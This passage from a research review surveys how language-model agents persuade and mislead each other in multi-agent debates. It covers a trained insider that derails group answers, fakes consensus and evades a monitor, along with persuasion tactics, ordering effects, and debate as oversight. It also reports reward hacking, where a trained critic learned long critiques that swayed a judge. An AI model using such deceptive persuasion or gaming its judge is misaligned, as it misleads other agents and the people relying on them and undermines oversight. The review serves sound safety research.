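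The insider also lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points on four question sets it hadn't been trained on, including graduate-level science and logical reasoning. It kept about 90% of its effect when the experimenters reworded the honest agents' instructions.

### What the insider learned to do

Ju, Sun and colleagues report that the trained insider's messages present a derivation that seems to lead to the target answer, confidently assert that this answer is correct, and claim that the group already agrees on it. In one debate over the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an honest agent that had correctly answered 10 switched to 12 after reading the insider's derivation, even though the other two honest agents had also said 10.

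A persuader that claims other agents agree with it exploits their tendency to follow the majority, even though they can easily check the claim by looking at each other's answers. Cui and Du (2025) found in *MAD-SPEAR* that a single compromised agent sharply lowered a debate's accuracy by posing as several supporters of a wrong answer. A monitoring model identified the insider in only 13% of debates.

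The honest agents were easier to persuade than they might have been, because their instructions limited each argument to one to three sentences, which left little room to work through a problem in writing. One of them was also suggestible, but that can't account for the whole result. The three averaged 25.4% accuracy, so even if the suggestible agent got every question wrong, the other two would have averaged only 38%.

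### Preventing a group from agreeing

In a second experiment, Ju, Sun and colleagues gave the insider a different aim, to keep three honest agents from gathering at one position. The honest agents start at random whole-number positions between 0 and 20 and try to meet within ten rounds. In each round, every agent sends a short message and chooses where to move. One honest agent is stubborn, one is suggestible and one is neutral.

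The honest agents gathered in 46% of games without an insider and in 14% with the trained insider. The rate was 32% with an insider that was instructed but not trained, about the same as with an agent that moved at random (30%). It was 23% with an insider that learned where to move but not what to say, so learning to write the messages as well lowered the rate by another 9 points.

Even with 50 rounds to play, a group with four honest agents gathered less often when the insider was present, in 35% of games compared with 64% without it. But the insider needed to reach its targets directly. In groups of six where it could exchange messages with only one other agent, it didn't make agreement any less likely.

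Ju, Sun and colleagues also tried the insider on six other open models in this game, without retraining it. It was the most effective attacker against four of them. An instructed persuader did slightly better against Qwen2.5-14B. Against Gemma-3-12B, the insider reduced the success rate from 94% to 75%, with or without reinforcement learning.

The debates had no such test, so the fall from 69% to 25% applies only to one 9-billion-parameter model, attacked by an insider that had studied it beforehand. That preparation may not be hard to obtain. A world model trained on 3,000 logged debates worked about as well as one trained on 11,500, and in the gathering game the world model could infer most of the agents' personalities from transcripts alone. But the largest model in any of these tests had 32 billion parameters, so the tests don't show how well a trained insider would do against the strongest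 current models.

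## What makes an argument persuasive to a language model

Ju, Sun and colleagues' insider combined several tactics in its messages, so its success doesn't show which tactics were effective. Other researchers have varied the features of a message roughly one at a time. Their results suggest that the number and position of the messages supporting an answer influence a model more than their style does. Most rhetorical tactics make a message more persuasive to some models and less persuasive to others.

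### Eleven psychological strategies

Before training their persuaders, Ju, Chen and colleagues tried telling models how to argue. They took eleven strategies from psychology and had each of four models use them to try to convince a copy of itself of 1,919 false facts. The table shows the percentage of these facts that the copy accepted, for nine of the strategies. Each figure in the GPT-4o column is an approximate average across four topics.

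| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 44 | 68 | 19 |
| Easy-to-read wording | 41 | 53 | 76 | 30 |
| Repetition | 26 | 55 | 73 | 23 |
| Scarcity | 42 | 46 | 69 | 23 |
| Claimed authority | 33 | 42 | 61 | 21 |
| Strong arguments | 32 | 41 | 65 | 17 |
| Many arguments | 24 | 48 | 70 | 17 |
| Claimed agreement by others | 21 | 43 | 71 | 11 |
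| Appeal to future feelings | 26 | 43 | 69 | 19 |
| Flattery | 21 | 34 | 66 | 8 |

In tests by Ju, Chen and colleagues, easy-to-read wording was the only strategy that beat the persuader's default approach for all four models on all four topics (people, geography, culture and everyday life). The best strategy still varied with the model and the topic, and the researchers conclude that no strategy suits every situation.

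Repetition raised the success rate by 11 points with Qwen and 5 with Falcon, but lowered it by 3 with Llama. Flattery did worse than no strategy with every model. Which strategy worked could also depend on the claim. GPT-4o accepted that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris when the persuader posed as a scholar, but not when the persuader listed many reasons. When the claim was that the Royal Society of British Artists uses Thai as its language, listing many reasons worked and posing as a scholar did not.

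Each model both wrote and read the messages, so the table can't separate a model's susceptibility to a tactic from its skill at using it. For example, Llama may resist repetition, or it may just use repetition poorly.

### Agreement among peers

In those tests, the persuader gained at most 3 points by claiming that others agreed, and lost 8 with Llama and GPT-4o. Actual agreement has a much larger effect. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one representative agent read the answers of five peers, each with a one-sentence reason, and then gave a final answer. Zero to five of the peers were adversaries, who argued for the same wrong option. All six agents ran on the same model, and the researchers shuffled the order of the messages.

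Some of the questions came from BBQ, a set of short stories about people that tests for social bias. The unambiguous stories contain the answer, but for the ambiguous ones the right response is that there isn't enough information to tell. The table shows the representative's accuracy (%) on stories involving gender and on science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Representative and task | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
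|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ambiguous stories | 97 | 98 | 96 | 83 | 38 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, stories that give the answer | 93 | 93 | 91 | 66 | 50 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, stories that give the answer | 83 | 81 | 65 | 40 | 27 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, science and maths | 54 | 51 | 48 | 41 | 29 | 20 |

GPT-4o mostly resisted one or two adversaries, but its accuracy dropped quickly once adversaries were the majority. Reasoning before answering helped only partly. The accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini fell from 99% to 72% on questions about race whose answers were given in the accompanying story, when all five of its peers were GPT-4o adversaries.

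The experiment probably overstates the effect of social pressure. The instructions told the representative to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so a model that agreed with five unanimous peers was partly following instructions. Each added adversary also replaced an honest peer, so some of the fall must come from losing correct messages rather than from reading wrong ones, as with Nilayam and colleagues' outsiders.

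Ko and colleagues also varied the adversaries' ability. With three adversaries, a Qwen2.5-7B representative scored 30% on MMLU-Pro when the adversaries also ran on Qwen2.5-7B, and 23% when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The representative had no information about which model wrote each message, so the difference must come from the messages themselves.

### Length and supporting detail

Ko and colleagues tested the effect of length with one adversary and four honest peers, lengthening only the adversary's reason from one sentence to three paragraphs (about 55 to 250 words with Qwen2.5-14B). On stories that gave the answer, the representative's accuracy fell from 81% to 72% for gender and from 91% to 81% for race. It barely changed on ambiguous stories. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy for either Qwen model was at most 2.7 points lower with the longest message than with the shortest.

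The large effect may be specific to these stories. Ko and colleagues publish four examples of a representative explaining a wrong decision, and in three of them it had decided that the text didn't give enough information. In one, the story described a woman as an experienced therapist who was able to help, but a five-sentence message convinced the representative that it was impossible to tell who provided the counselling. A model already cautious about stereotypes may need little persuasion to give that answer. A longer message can also contain more arguments, and the experiment had no control that added words without adding reasons.

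An older experiment found little benefit from added detail. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models two web passages with opposite answers to a contested question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which passage the model agreed with. They then edited the passages. Adding information or scientific references, or making the text sound more confident, either had no effect or made a passage less convincing. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made it considerably more convincing. The models' ratings of single passages were a poor guide to what convinced them, since the ratings had little to do with which passages the models agreed with.

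Those models date from 2023, and their instructions told them to use only the supplied text, so they couldn't check a claim against what they already knew. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested newer ones on 15 appeal cases that had split the real judges. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty other set-ups, covering different models and amounts of reasoning, acted as judges. Each judge read one argument per side, from different advocates. If two advocates won m₁ and m₂ of their n contests before a judge, that judge's persuadability is

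$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

The researchers assigned sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy would score about 0, and one that always sided with the same advocate would score 0.5. For the strongest and weakest advocates, usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, which means the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

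Some of that advantage came from legal substance. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. Across four judges, the informed side won a majority of verdicts in all eight match-ups, ranging from 51% to 68%. Only one result was statistically significant by itself, and because the match-ups shared the same cases and advocates, the eight wins are weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

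The judge models also responded to something that two law graduates didn't value. The graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side, and both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the judge models did. But neither graduate rated GPT-4o's lowest, while the judge models consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are a rough standard.

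Making more arguments helped an advocate with some judges and hurt with others. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the side with more arguments, which won 55–59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side with fewer. However, the argument counts are not very reliable. A model produced them, and when two people counted the arguments in 50 submissions, their counts matched on only one submission.

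### Claimed expertise, confidence and emotion

Ko and colleagues had up to three adversaries present themselves as experts, argue from logic and evidence, or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made adversaries more effective against Qwen2.5-7B, and on some stories the styles made them less effective. Against Qwen2.5-14B, the expert and logical styles lowered accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject area. All three styles lowered accuracy on ambiguous stories, by up to 7 points, but none did on stories that gave the answer.

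Claimed expertise may matter most when there is little else to go on. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varied both the evidence for a counterclaim and the authority behind it, and found that when the evidence was weak, higher authority alone moved the models further. Some models never changed their position on certain topics, whatever the authority or evidence. In Ju, Chen and colleagues' tests, where the listener usually knew the true fact, claimed authority gained 4 points with Llama and lost 7 with Falcon.

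Emotional appeals show a similar pattern. They worked on Qwen2.5-14B when the stories were ambiguous. But in Ju, Chen and colleagues' tests, asking listeners to imagine their future feelings changed success by no more than 3 points in any of the four models. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, a man stands by awkwardly while a woman consoles a friend after a break-up, and the question is who failed to respond with compassion. Three honest peers named the man. Two adversaries argued emotionally that the woman had dominated the conversation, and the representative chose her because their view was "more nuanced".

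The effect of confidence is harder to assess because persuaders in these experiments are usually told to sound certain, which leaves no hesitant persuader for comparison. Wan and colleagues did vary confidence and found that it made text no more persuasive, but their passages came from web pages rather than from agents in a conversation.

### Speaking order

Even when agents write at the same time, each reads the others' messages in some order. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, changed only that order. Ten agents debated each question and revised their answers once. When the researchers put the correct solutions last, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 41% to 64%. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 87% to 90%, and a stronger model that already scored 99.6% had almost no room to improve. On maths problems, accuracy rose by at most 6.6 points.

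Wrong solutions also had more influence when they came last. For three questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions and added them to the input in different orders. About 20 solutions placed after 40 opposing ones were enough to change the outcome by 50%. They also propose putting the most common answer last, which raised accuracy by up to 9.6 points in honest groups. If a persuader has already won over most of the group, this rule would put the persuader's answer last, where it has the most influence.

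Either the earlier or the later argument can have the advantage. In Wiesmeier and colleagues' study, the leader was more easily misled when the bad adviser spoke first. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides in their legal cases, three judges showed a significant preference for the side they read first and five for the side they read second.

The swap changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, but some of these would have changed anyway. When given no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro with its larger reasoning allowance returned its usual verdict 92% of the time. Two runs with that consistency can disagree on up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases, so chance could explain its 11% without any effect of order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same allowance, was 97% consistent. Chance could explain changes in at most 6% of its verdicts, but 18% changed.

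### Why models give way

The most direct evidence comes from inside the models. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied multiple-choice questions that four families of open models answered correctly until they read a passage arguing for a wrong option. They traced the change to a few attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In outline, the process has three steps:

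1. Components in earlier layers pick up keywords in the persuasive passage, such as the name of a country.
2. They change a single feature in the model's representation of the answer options, which makes the passage's target stand out.
3. A few heads in the middle layers turn to that option and copy it into the answer.

Sun and colleagues tested each step by intervening in the model. They ran it on the persuasive text but replaced one component's output with its output for a neutral text. In Llama-3, replacing the output of a single attention head raised the probability of the correct option by 47 percentage points on average. Changing only where that head attended raised it by 42 points. Increasing the feature for any option made the model choose that option more often.

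This supports the idea that models treat text in their input as a reason for an answer without first judging whether the reason is good. The researchers found the same mechanism when the added text was an instruction to prefer one source over others, with no argument. The idea would also explain why an opening line about relevance helped Wan and colleagues' passages more than references did.

The persuaded models don't seem to have learned a new fact. When Ju, Chen and colleagues reworded a question, a persuaded model was less likely to repeat the falsehood, and its answers about related facts hardly changed.

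Still, Sun and colleagues' experiment involved no conversation. The models had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to reason, and the measurements cover only questions on which persuasion had worked. Models also don't respond equally to all evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that helpful evidence made models more confident, while conflicting evidence tended to make them less confident, but not statistically significantly so.

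Another explanation is that training rewards models for agreeing with people. Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the case and the argument, it reached the opposite verdict 11% of the time. When it also saw its own earlier answer, with the argument as a user's reply, it switched 55% of the time. The argument was no better, so the difference must come from the setting. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, a habit of agreeing with the user.

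But GPT-5.1 switched less when it saw its earlier answers (11%, down from 17%), and so did DeepSeek's models. The experiment also doesn't compare the same model with and without the training, so it can't show that training is responsible. The idea that a habit of deferring to users carries over to other agents is also conjecture.

Models might also confuse who said what, and so treat one agent's repeated claim as agreement among several. None of these experiments tests this, for example by switching the names on messages. In the break-up story, the representative correctly reported that three agents blamed the man and two blamed the woman, then sided with the two. This suggests that such confusion didn't cause its choice, though a model's account of its own reasoning isn't always reliable.

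Weak initial knowledge can't fully explain why models are persuaded. Sun and colleagues used only questions that the models answered correctly without the passage, and Ko and colleagues' adversaries succeeded even when the answer was in the text. Weak knowledge may still make persuasion easier, but the legal cases give no clear sign of it. Good advocacy mattered less in Irish cases than in American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, even though models have probably read much less Irish law.

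That could mean a judge needs some knowledge of the law to recognise the better argument. GPT-5-nano, run with minimal reasoning, was among the judges least affected by the quality of the advocates. When it heard only one side, it changed its verdict 82% of the time.

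## Whether true arguments beat false ones

A group could live with members that are easy to persuade if true arguments persuaded them more often than false ones. Its honest agents could then undo much of a persuader's work by arguing back. Testing this takes two measurements: the correction rate c, which is how often a true argument corrects a listener that starts out wrong, and the misleading rate m, which is how often a false argument misleads a listener that starts out right. The truth advantage is the difference:

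$$T = c - m$$

Either rate alone can be misleading. Suppose two listeners each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first accepts every argument, so its truth advantage is zero. It ends with 100 right answers if all the arguments are true and none if all are false. The second gives up 70% of its wrong answers when it hears a true argument and 20% of its right answers when it hears a false one. It ends with 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88 right answers if the arguments are true and 0.8 × 60 = 48 if they are false. The first listener would score higher on a test with only true arguments, but on an even mix of true and false arguments it would average 50 right answers and the second would average 68.

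A model that accepts every argument ends at 50% accuracy when half the arguments are true and half are false, whatever its accuracy beforehand. If it started below 50%, its accuracy rises, so it will seem to have learned from the arguments.

### Correcting and misleading the same models

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured both rates for nine models with a test called DuET-PD. It uses knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and safety questions whose correct option is the safe one. After answering a question, the model received three persuasive messages in turn, with no opposing arguments. The messages argued for the right answer if the model's first answer was wrong, and for a plausible wrong answer if its first answer was right.

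GPT-4o answered 55.9% of the knowledge questions correctly before hearing any arguments, 93.5% after true arguments and 27.3% after false ones. The 27.3% figure makes false arguments look more effective than they were, because GPT-4o had already answered 44% of the questions incorrectly. The table gives the percentage of initially wrong answers that true arguments corrected and of initially right answers that false arguments overturned.

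| Listener | Knowledge: corrected | Knowledge: misled | Safety: corrected | Safety: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 51 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 71 | 64 | 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95 | 86 | 61 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 97 | 72 | 94 |
| Average of nine models | 93 | 79 | 54 | 52 |

Llama-3.1-8B came close to accepting every argument. It initially answered 37% of the knowledge questions correctly, and its accuracy after true arguments and its accuracy after false ones average 50%. An even mix of the two would therefore have raised its accuracy by 13 points, even though it hardly distinguished between them. On safety questions, it was easier to mislead than to correct, as were four of the other six open models.

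On knowledge questions, true arguments persuaded all nine models more often than false ones did, but the quality of the arguments may not be the reason. When the messages only restated an answer, the two GPT-4o models gave up 78% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones, across both sets of questions. Adding evidence raised these figures to 86% and 41%. Evidence helped both sides about equally, so the gap between them was about as large without it.

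The gap probably comes from what the listener already knows, since a model that gets a question wrong is often unsure of its answer and changes it more easily under any challenge. The pooled figures also exaggerate the gap, because more of the models' right answers were on safety questions, where they were harder to persuade. Pushing models that were already wrong towards a different wrong answer would help show whether their uncertainty or the truth of the argument explains the gap, but DuET-PD has no such control.

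### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

A listener's knowledge matters much less if the questions are about a text it has never seen. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. A judge then chose between the answers without seeing the story. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

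Without help, model judges picked the right answer 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Reading a debate raised this to 76%. Hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time, raised it only to 54%. Human judges scored 60% unaided, 88% with a debate and 78% with an adviser.

Khan and colleagues were testing an idea that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising advanced AI. They argued that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so in a contest between two equally skilled debaters the honest one should tend to win. To see whether skill favours honesty, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. Under this system, a debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

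$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Each debater had one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. If the two ratings are equal, a judge watching two copies of that debater will be right half the time. If the rating for right answers is 200 points higher, the judge will be right 76% of the time. Debaters generally had higher ratings when defending the right answer. This gap widened as debaters became more persuasive, so judges' verdicts became more accurate.

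With a lone adviser, persuasiveness had the opposite effect and lowered the judge's accuracy. Choosing the best of several drafts improved advisers' arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones.

The advantage of arguing for the true answer in these debates also depended heavily on quotations. Model judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote from the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. When no one can quote the story, a debater can make up a version in which its answer is correct, and the judge has no way to tell.

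Some evidence suggests that lies are harder to defend under questioning. When a model judge questioned a lone adviser for more rounds, advisers defending wrong answers became less persuasive. But in debates, letting human judges ask questions did not improve their accuracy, and extra rounds made weaker model judges less accurate.

True arguments may have an advantage partly because the debaters tend to avoid lying. Khan and colleagues found that models defending a wrong answer often conceded, and they had to change the instructions and choose more plausible wrong answers to reduce this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs, even on subjective questions, where neither side is simply true. A persuader trained to win, such as the insider that Ju, Sun and colleagues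 built, might not have this weakness when arguing for a falsehood.

### When the judge can see everything

When debaters can read a text that the judge can't, they have information to give the judge. In most groups of agents, however, everyone can read the question and attempt it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations across nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. On the three tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma-7B. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma-7B did better on these questions answering alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

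Debaters were still more persuasive when defending the right answer. But on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, this advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more skilled, so Khan and colleagues' most encouraging result may not extend far beyond reading comprehension.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested advisers that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, so an adviser that chose wrongly was much like an honest agent that had made a mistake. Judges found these advisers equally convincing whether their answers were right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges were much better at noticing wrong answers, though somewhat more likely to reject right ones. Judges may have struggled with mistaken advisers partly because questions that a strong adviser gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too.

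An opponent seems to help when it adds information the judge lacks and the judge checks the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, a second model (the critic) say whether it agreed, and a weaker model judge the solution. Adding the critic improved the judgements in three of five pairings, mainly by helping judges reject wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually worked through the problem itself.

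In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to read. One judge, gpt-oss-20b, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single informed objection may provide most of the benefit of a debate.

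Experiments with newer models have not settled whether true arguments beat false ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements about technologies such as supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no private source to quote from. The human judges were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate but barely changed after they heard a single adviser.

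These judges began below 50%, so random guessing would also have improved their score. When Carro and colleagues added judges who read the same debates before a group discussion, 61% of the combined sample ended up with the right answer. With more than 200 judges, that is clearly better than chance, but it is a much smaller advantage for true arguments than Khan and colleagues' 88%.

Model judges varied more. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance.

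The same model can be both persuader and opponent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to write maths solutions that a weaker judge would accept. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions' accuracy fell. Training the model to act as a critic as well kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 73% to 75%.

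That result required a 150-word limit on each critique. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic learned to write long critiques, which the judge favoured, and won almost every time. Since most of the solutions were correct, it must have persuaded the judge to reject many of them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, but it learned slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic and too hard to change for the critic to learn from them.

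### A plain truth against a forceful falsehood

The truth advantage can also fail because the true side argues badly. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave one agent the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question and told it to explain the answer neutrally. A second agent defended a false answer with emotion and complete certainty. For example, when asked whether sharks can get cancer, it replied that their unique immune system prevents it. Each agent wrote once, without seeing the other's message, and a third copy of the same model chose between their answers.

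Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that the judges sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. To capture this, they weight each mistake by how sure the judge was. If cᵢ is the judge's confidence on question i, their measure is

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\text{sum of } c_i \text{ over questions where the falsehood won}}{\text{sum of } c_i \text{ over all questions}}$$

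Suppose a judge chooses the falsehood on two questions out of ten, with a confidence of 0.9 on those two and 0.5 on the other eight. The unweighted rate is 20%, and the rate weighted by confidence is 1.8 / 5.8, or 31%.

Most models had their lowest weighted rate of being fooled when the agents could write up to 90–120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers gave the judge too little information, while longer ones allowed more rhetoric. Most models were also fooled more often on ordinary questions than on those designed to trick them.

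The experiment always presented the true answer plainly and the false one forcefully, so it can't separate the effects of style and content. It also doesn't compare the judges' verdicts with the answers they would have given unaided. The setup resembles a common situation in a group, where an honest agent states its answer and a persuader argues forcefully for another, except that the honest agent here could not reply as it could in a debate.

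In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. When a single adviser disagreed with them, with no opposing adviser to reply, it corrected 75% of those who started wrong and misled 51% of those who started right, a 24-point advantage for the truth. The advisers could cite reference sources whether they argued for the truth or against it.

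Adding an opponent mainly helped people who were already right to keep their answers. Among those with little confidence in their first answer, 12% of correct answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 41% after hearing one adviser. The share of wrong answers that became right was similar (62% compared with 54%), and the difference could be chance. Debate had a smaller advantage among people who started out confident. They gave up wrong answers less often after a debate (33%) than after hearing one adviser (42%), though this difference could also be chance.

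### Judges outside the debate and peers inside it

In all these experiments the judge takes no part in the debate, so it has no position to defend and no majority to join, unlike the members of a group that debates and then votes. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compared the two arrangements. When smaller models debated general knowledge questions, an outside judge's decisions were more accurate than the other methods. The gain was smaller with stronger debaters and on legal and multi-step problems. The judge was a strong model, so its accuracy may have come from its greater knowledge rather than from being outside the debate.

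Carro and colleagues tested what happens when judges persuade one another. Each panel had three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, whose instructions gave each a true or false belief about the general topic. The judges read a debate, answered separately and then discussed the question for three rounds. A judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The truth advantage was therefore −8 points, and it was similar in panels of seven.

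The majority's opinion influenced judges more than the truth did. Judges in the minority changed their answers three times as often as judges in the majority. When panels had to reach agreement, those in which two of the three judges held the true belief fell from 93% accuracy to 82% during the discussion.

The result reversed in seven-judge panels that mixed different models, where judges in the minority gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time. This fits Nilayam and colleagues' finding that an honest outsider made a group much more likely to correct itself. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different personal backgrounds, which may have contributed to the reversal. The planted beliefs also complicate all of the panel results, because a judge that kept a false belief may have been following its instructions rather than resisting a good argument.

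## Strong and weak models as persuaders and listeners

A debate among copies of one model can't show how capability affects persuasion. When Amayuelas and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, the honest agents became harder to mislead, but the persuader was now GPT-4o too. To separate a model's power to persuade from its resistance to persuasion, researchers have to test every model against every other, as both persuader and listener. A model's persuasiveness is its average success across listeners, and its susceptibility is its average tendency to give way across persuaders.

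In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) built such a grid from four open models with 20 to 72 billion parameters. A listener labelled a short text, for instance as literal or sarcastic, then read a peer's opposite label and explanation before choosing again. The researchers repeated each step ten times and measured how much the peer's message raised the probability that the listener chose the peer's label. If a listener chose "sarcastic" two times out of ten alone and nine times after reading the peer's message, the peer's influence was 0.7.

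Influence exceeded 0.5 in most pairings. Susceptibility varied about twice as much as persuasiveness (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10), so the outcome depended more on the listener than on the persuader. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-20b were both persuasive, but Gemma-3-27B was the easiest model to persuade on all three tasks, while gpt-oss-20b was hard to persuade. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that models differ far more in susceptibility than in persuasiveness when they argue about moral dilemmas.

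### Persuasive power

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, take their measure of persuasive power from the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow set out in 2011. The theory shows how a sender can influence even a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose a listener thinks a plan has a 30% chance of being sound and will approve it only if that chance reaches 50%. The sender commits to a test that passes every sound plan and three in seven unsound ones. The chance of a pass is then

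$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

Half of the plans that pass are sound, so a pass raises the listener's belief that a plan is sound to exactly 50%. The listener approves 60% of the time, although it would never have approved without the test.

In the experiments, models argued in ordinary language for a claim on a contested topic. The listener, Llama-3.1-8B, gave its view on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The table shows how many points the listener's view moved towards the persuader's side on average.

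| Persuader | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after reinforcement learning | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The strongest models persuaded best, but size alone explains little of this, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama barely beat the 8-billion-parameter one. Training nearly doubled the smallest model's effect over three rounds. The listener again mattered at least as much as the persuader. Even before training, the smallest Llama moved Mistral-7B by 1.34 points over three rounds, more than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B.

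Strong models gained most of their advantage after the first round. Cheng and You found that larger models varied their messages more as the exchange went on, which may partly explain this. It may also explain why Laustsen and colleagues, whose persuaders sent only one message, found no consistent advantage for larger models. When they paired large and small models from the same family, the small Gemma and Llama models influenced their larger counterparts at least as much as the larger models influenced them. Only the small Qwen model did poorly against its larger counterpart.

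Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, let the persuader argue for five turns. Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 acted as persuaders, playing a user who debated topics such as a wealth tax or the death penalty with 13 AI assistants in Brazilian Portuguese. A separate model judged which side the assistant ended on.

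| Simulated user | Assistant started neutral | Assistant already held the opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.6% | 71.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77.3% | 58.6% |

The gap between the strongest and weakest user was about 6 points when the assistant started neutral and 12 when it already held a position. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that a persuader's strength matters mainly when it has to change an existing opinion, but the samples are too small to show that the second gap is larger than the first. The 6-point gap amounts to seven conversations out of 110. The 12-point gap, from about 200 conversations per user, is harder to attribute to chance.

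Some of the persuasive advantage of models that reason at length before answering may come from sending longer messages. In *Reasoning or Rambling*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models argue for wrong answers to questions that the listener had answered correctly. Persuaders succeeded 46% of the time when they sent only their argument and 66% when they included their reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length worked almost as well (62%), and repeating the conclusion worked better (71%). Letting the persuader reason first didn't reliably help when the listener couldn't see the reasoning.

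### Influence without arguments

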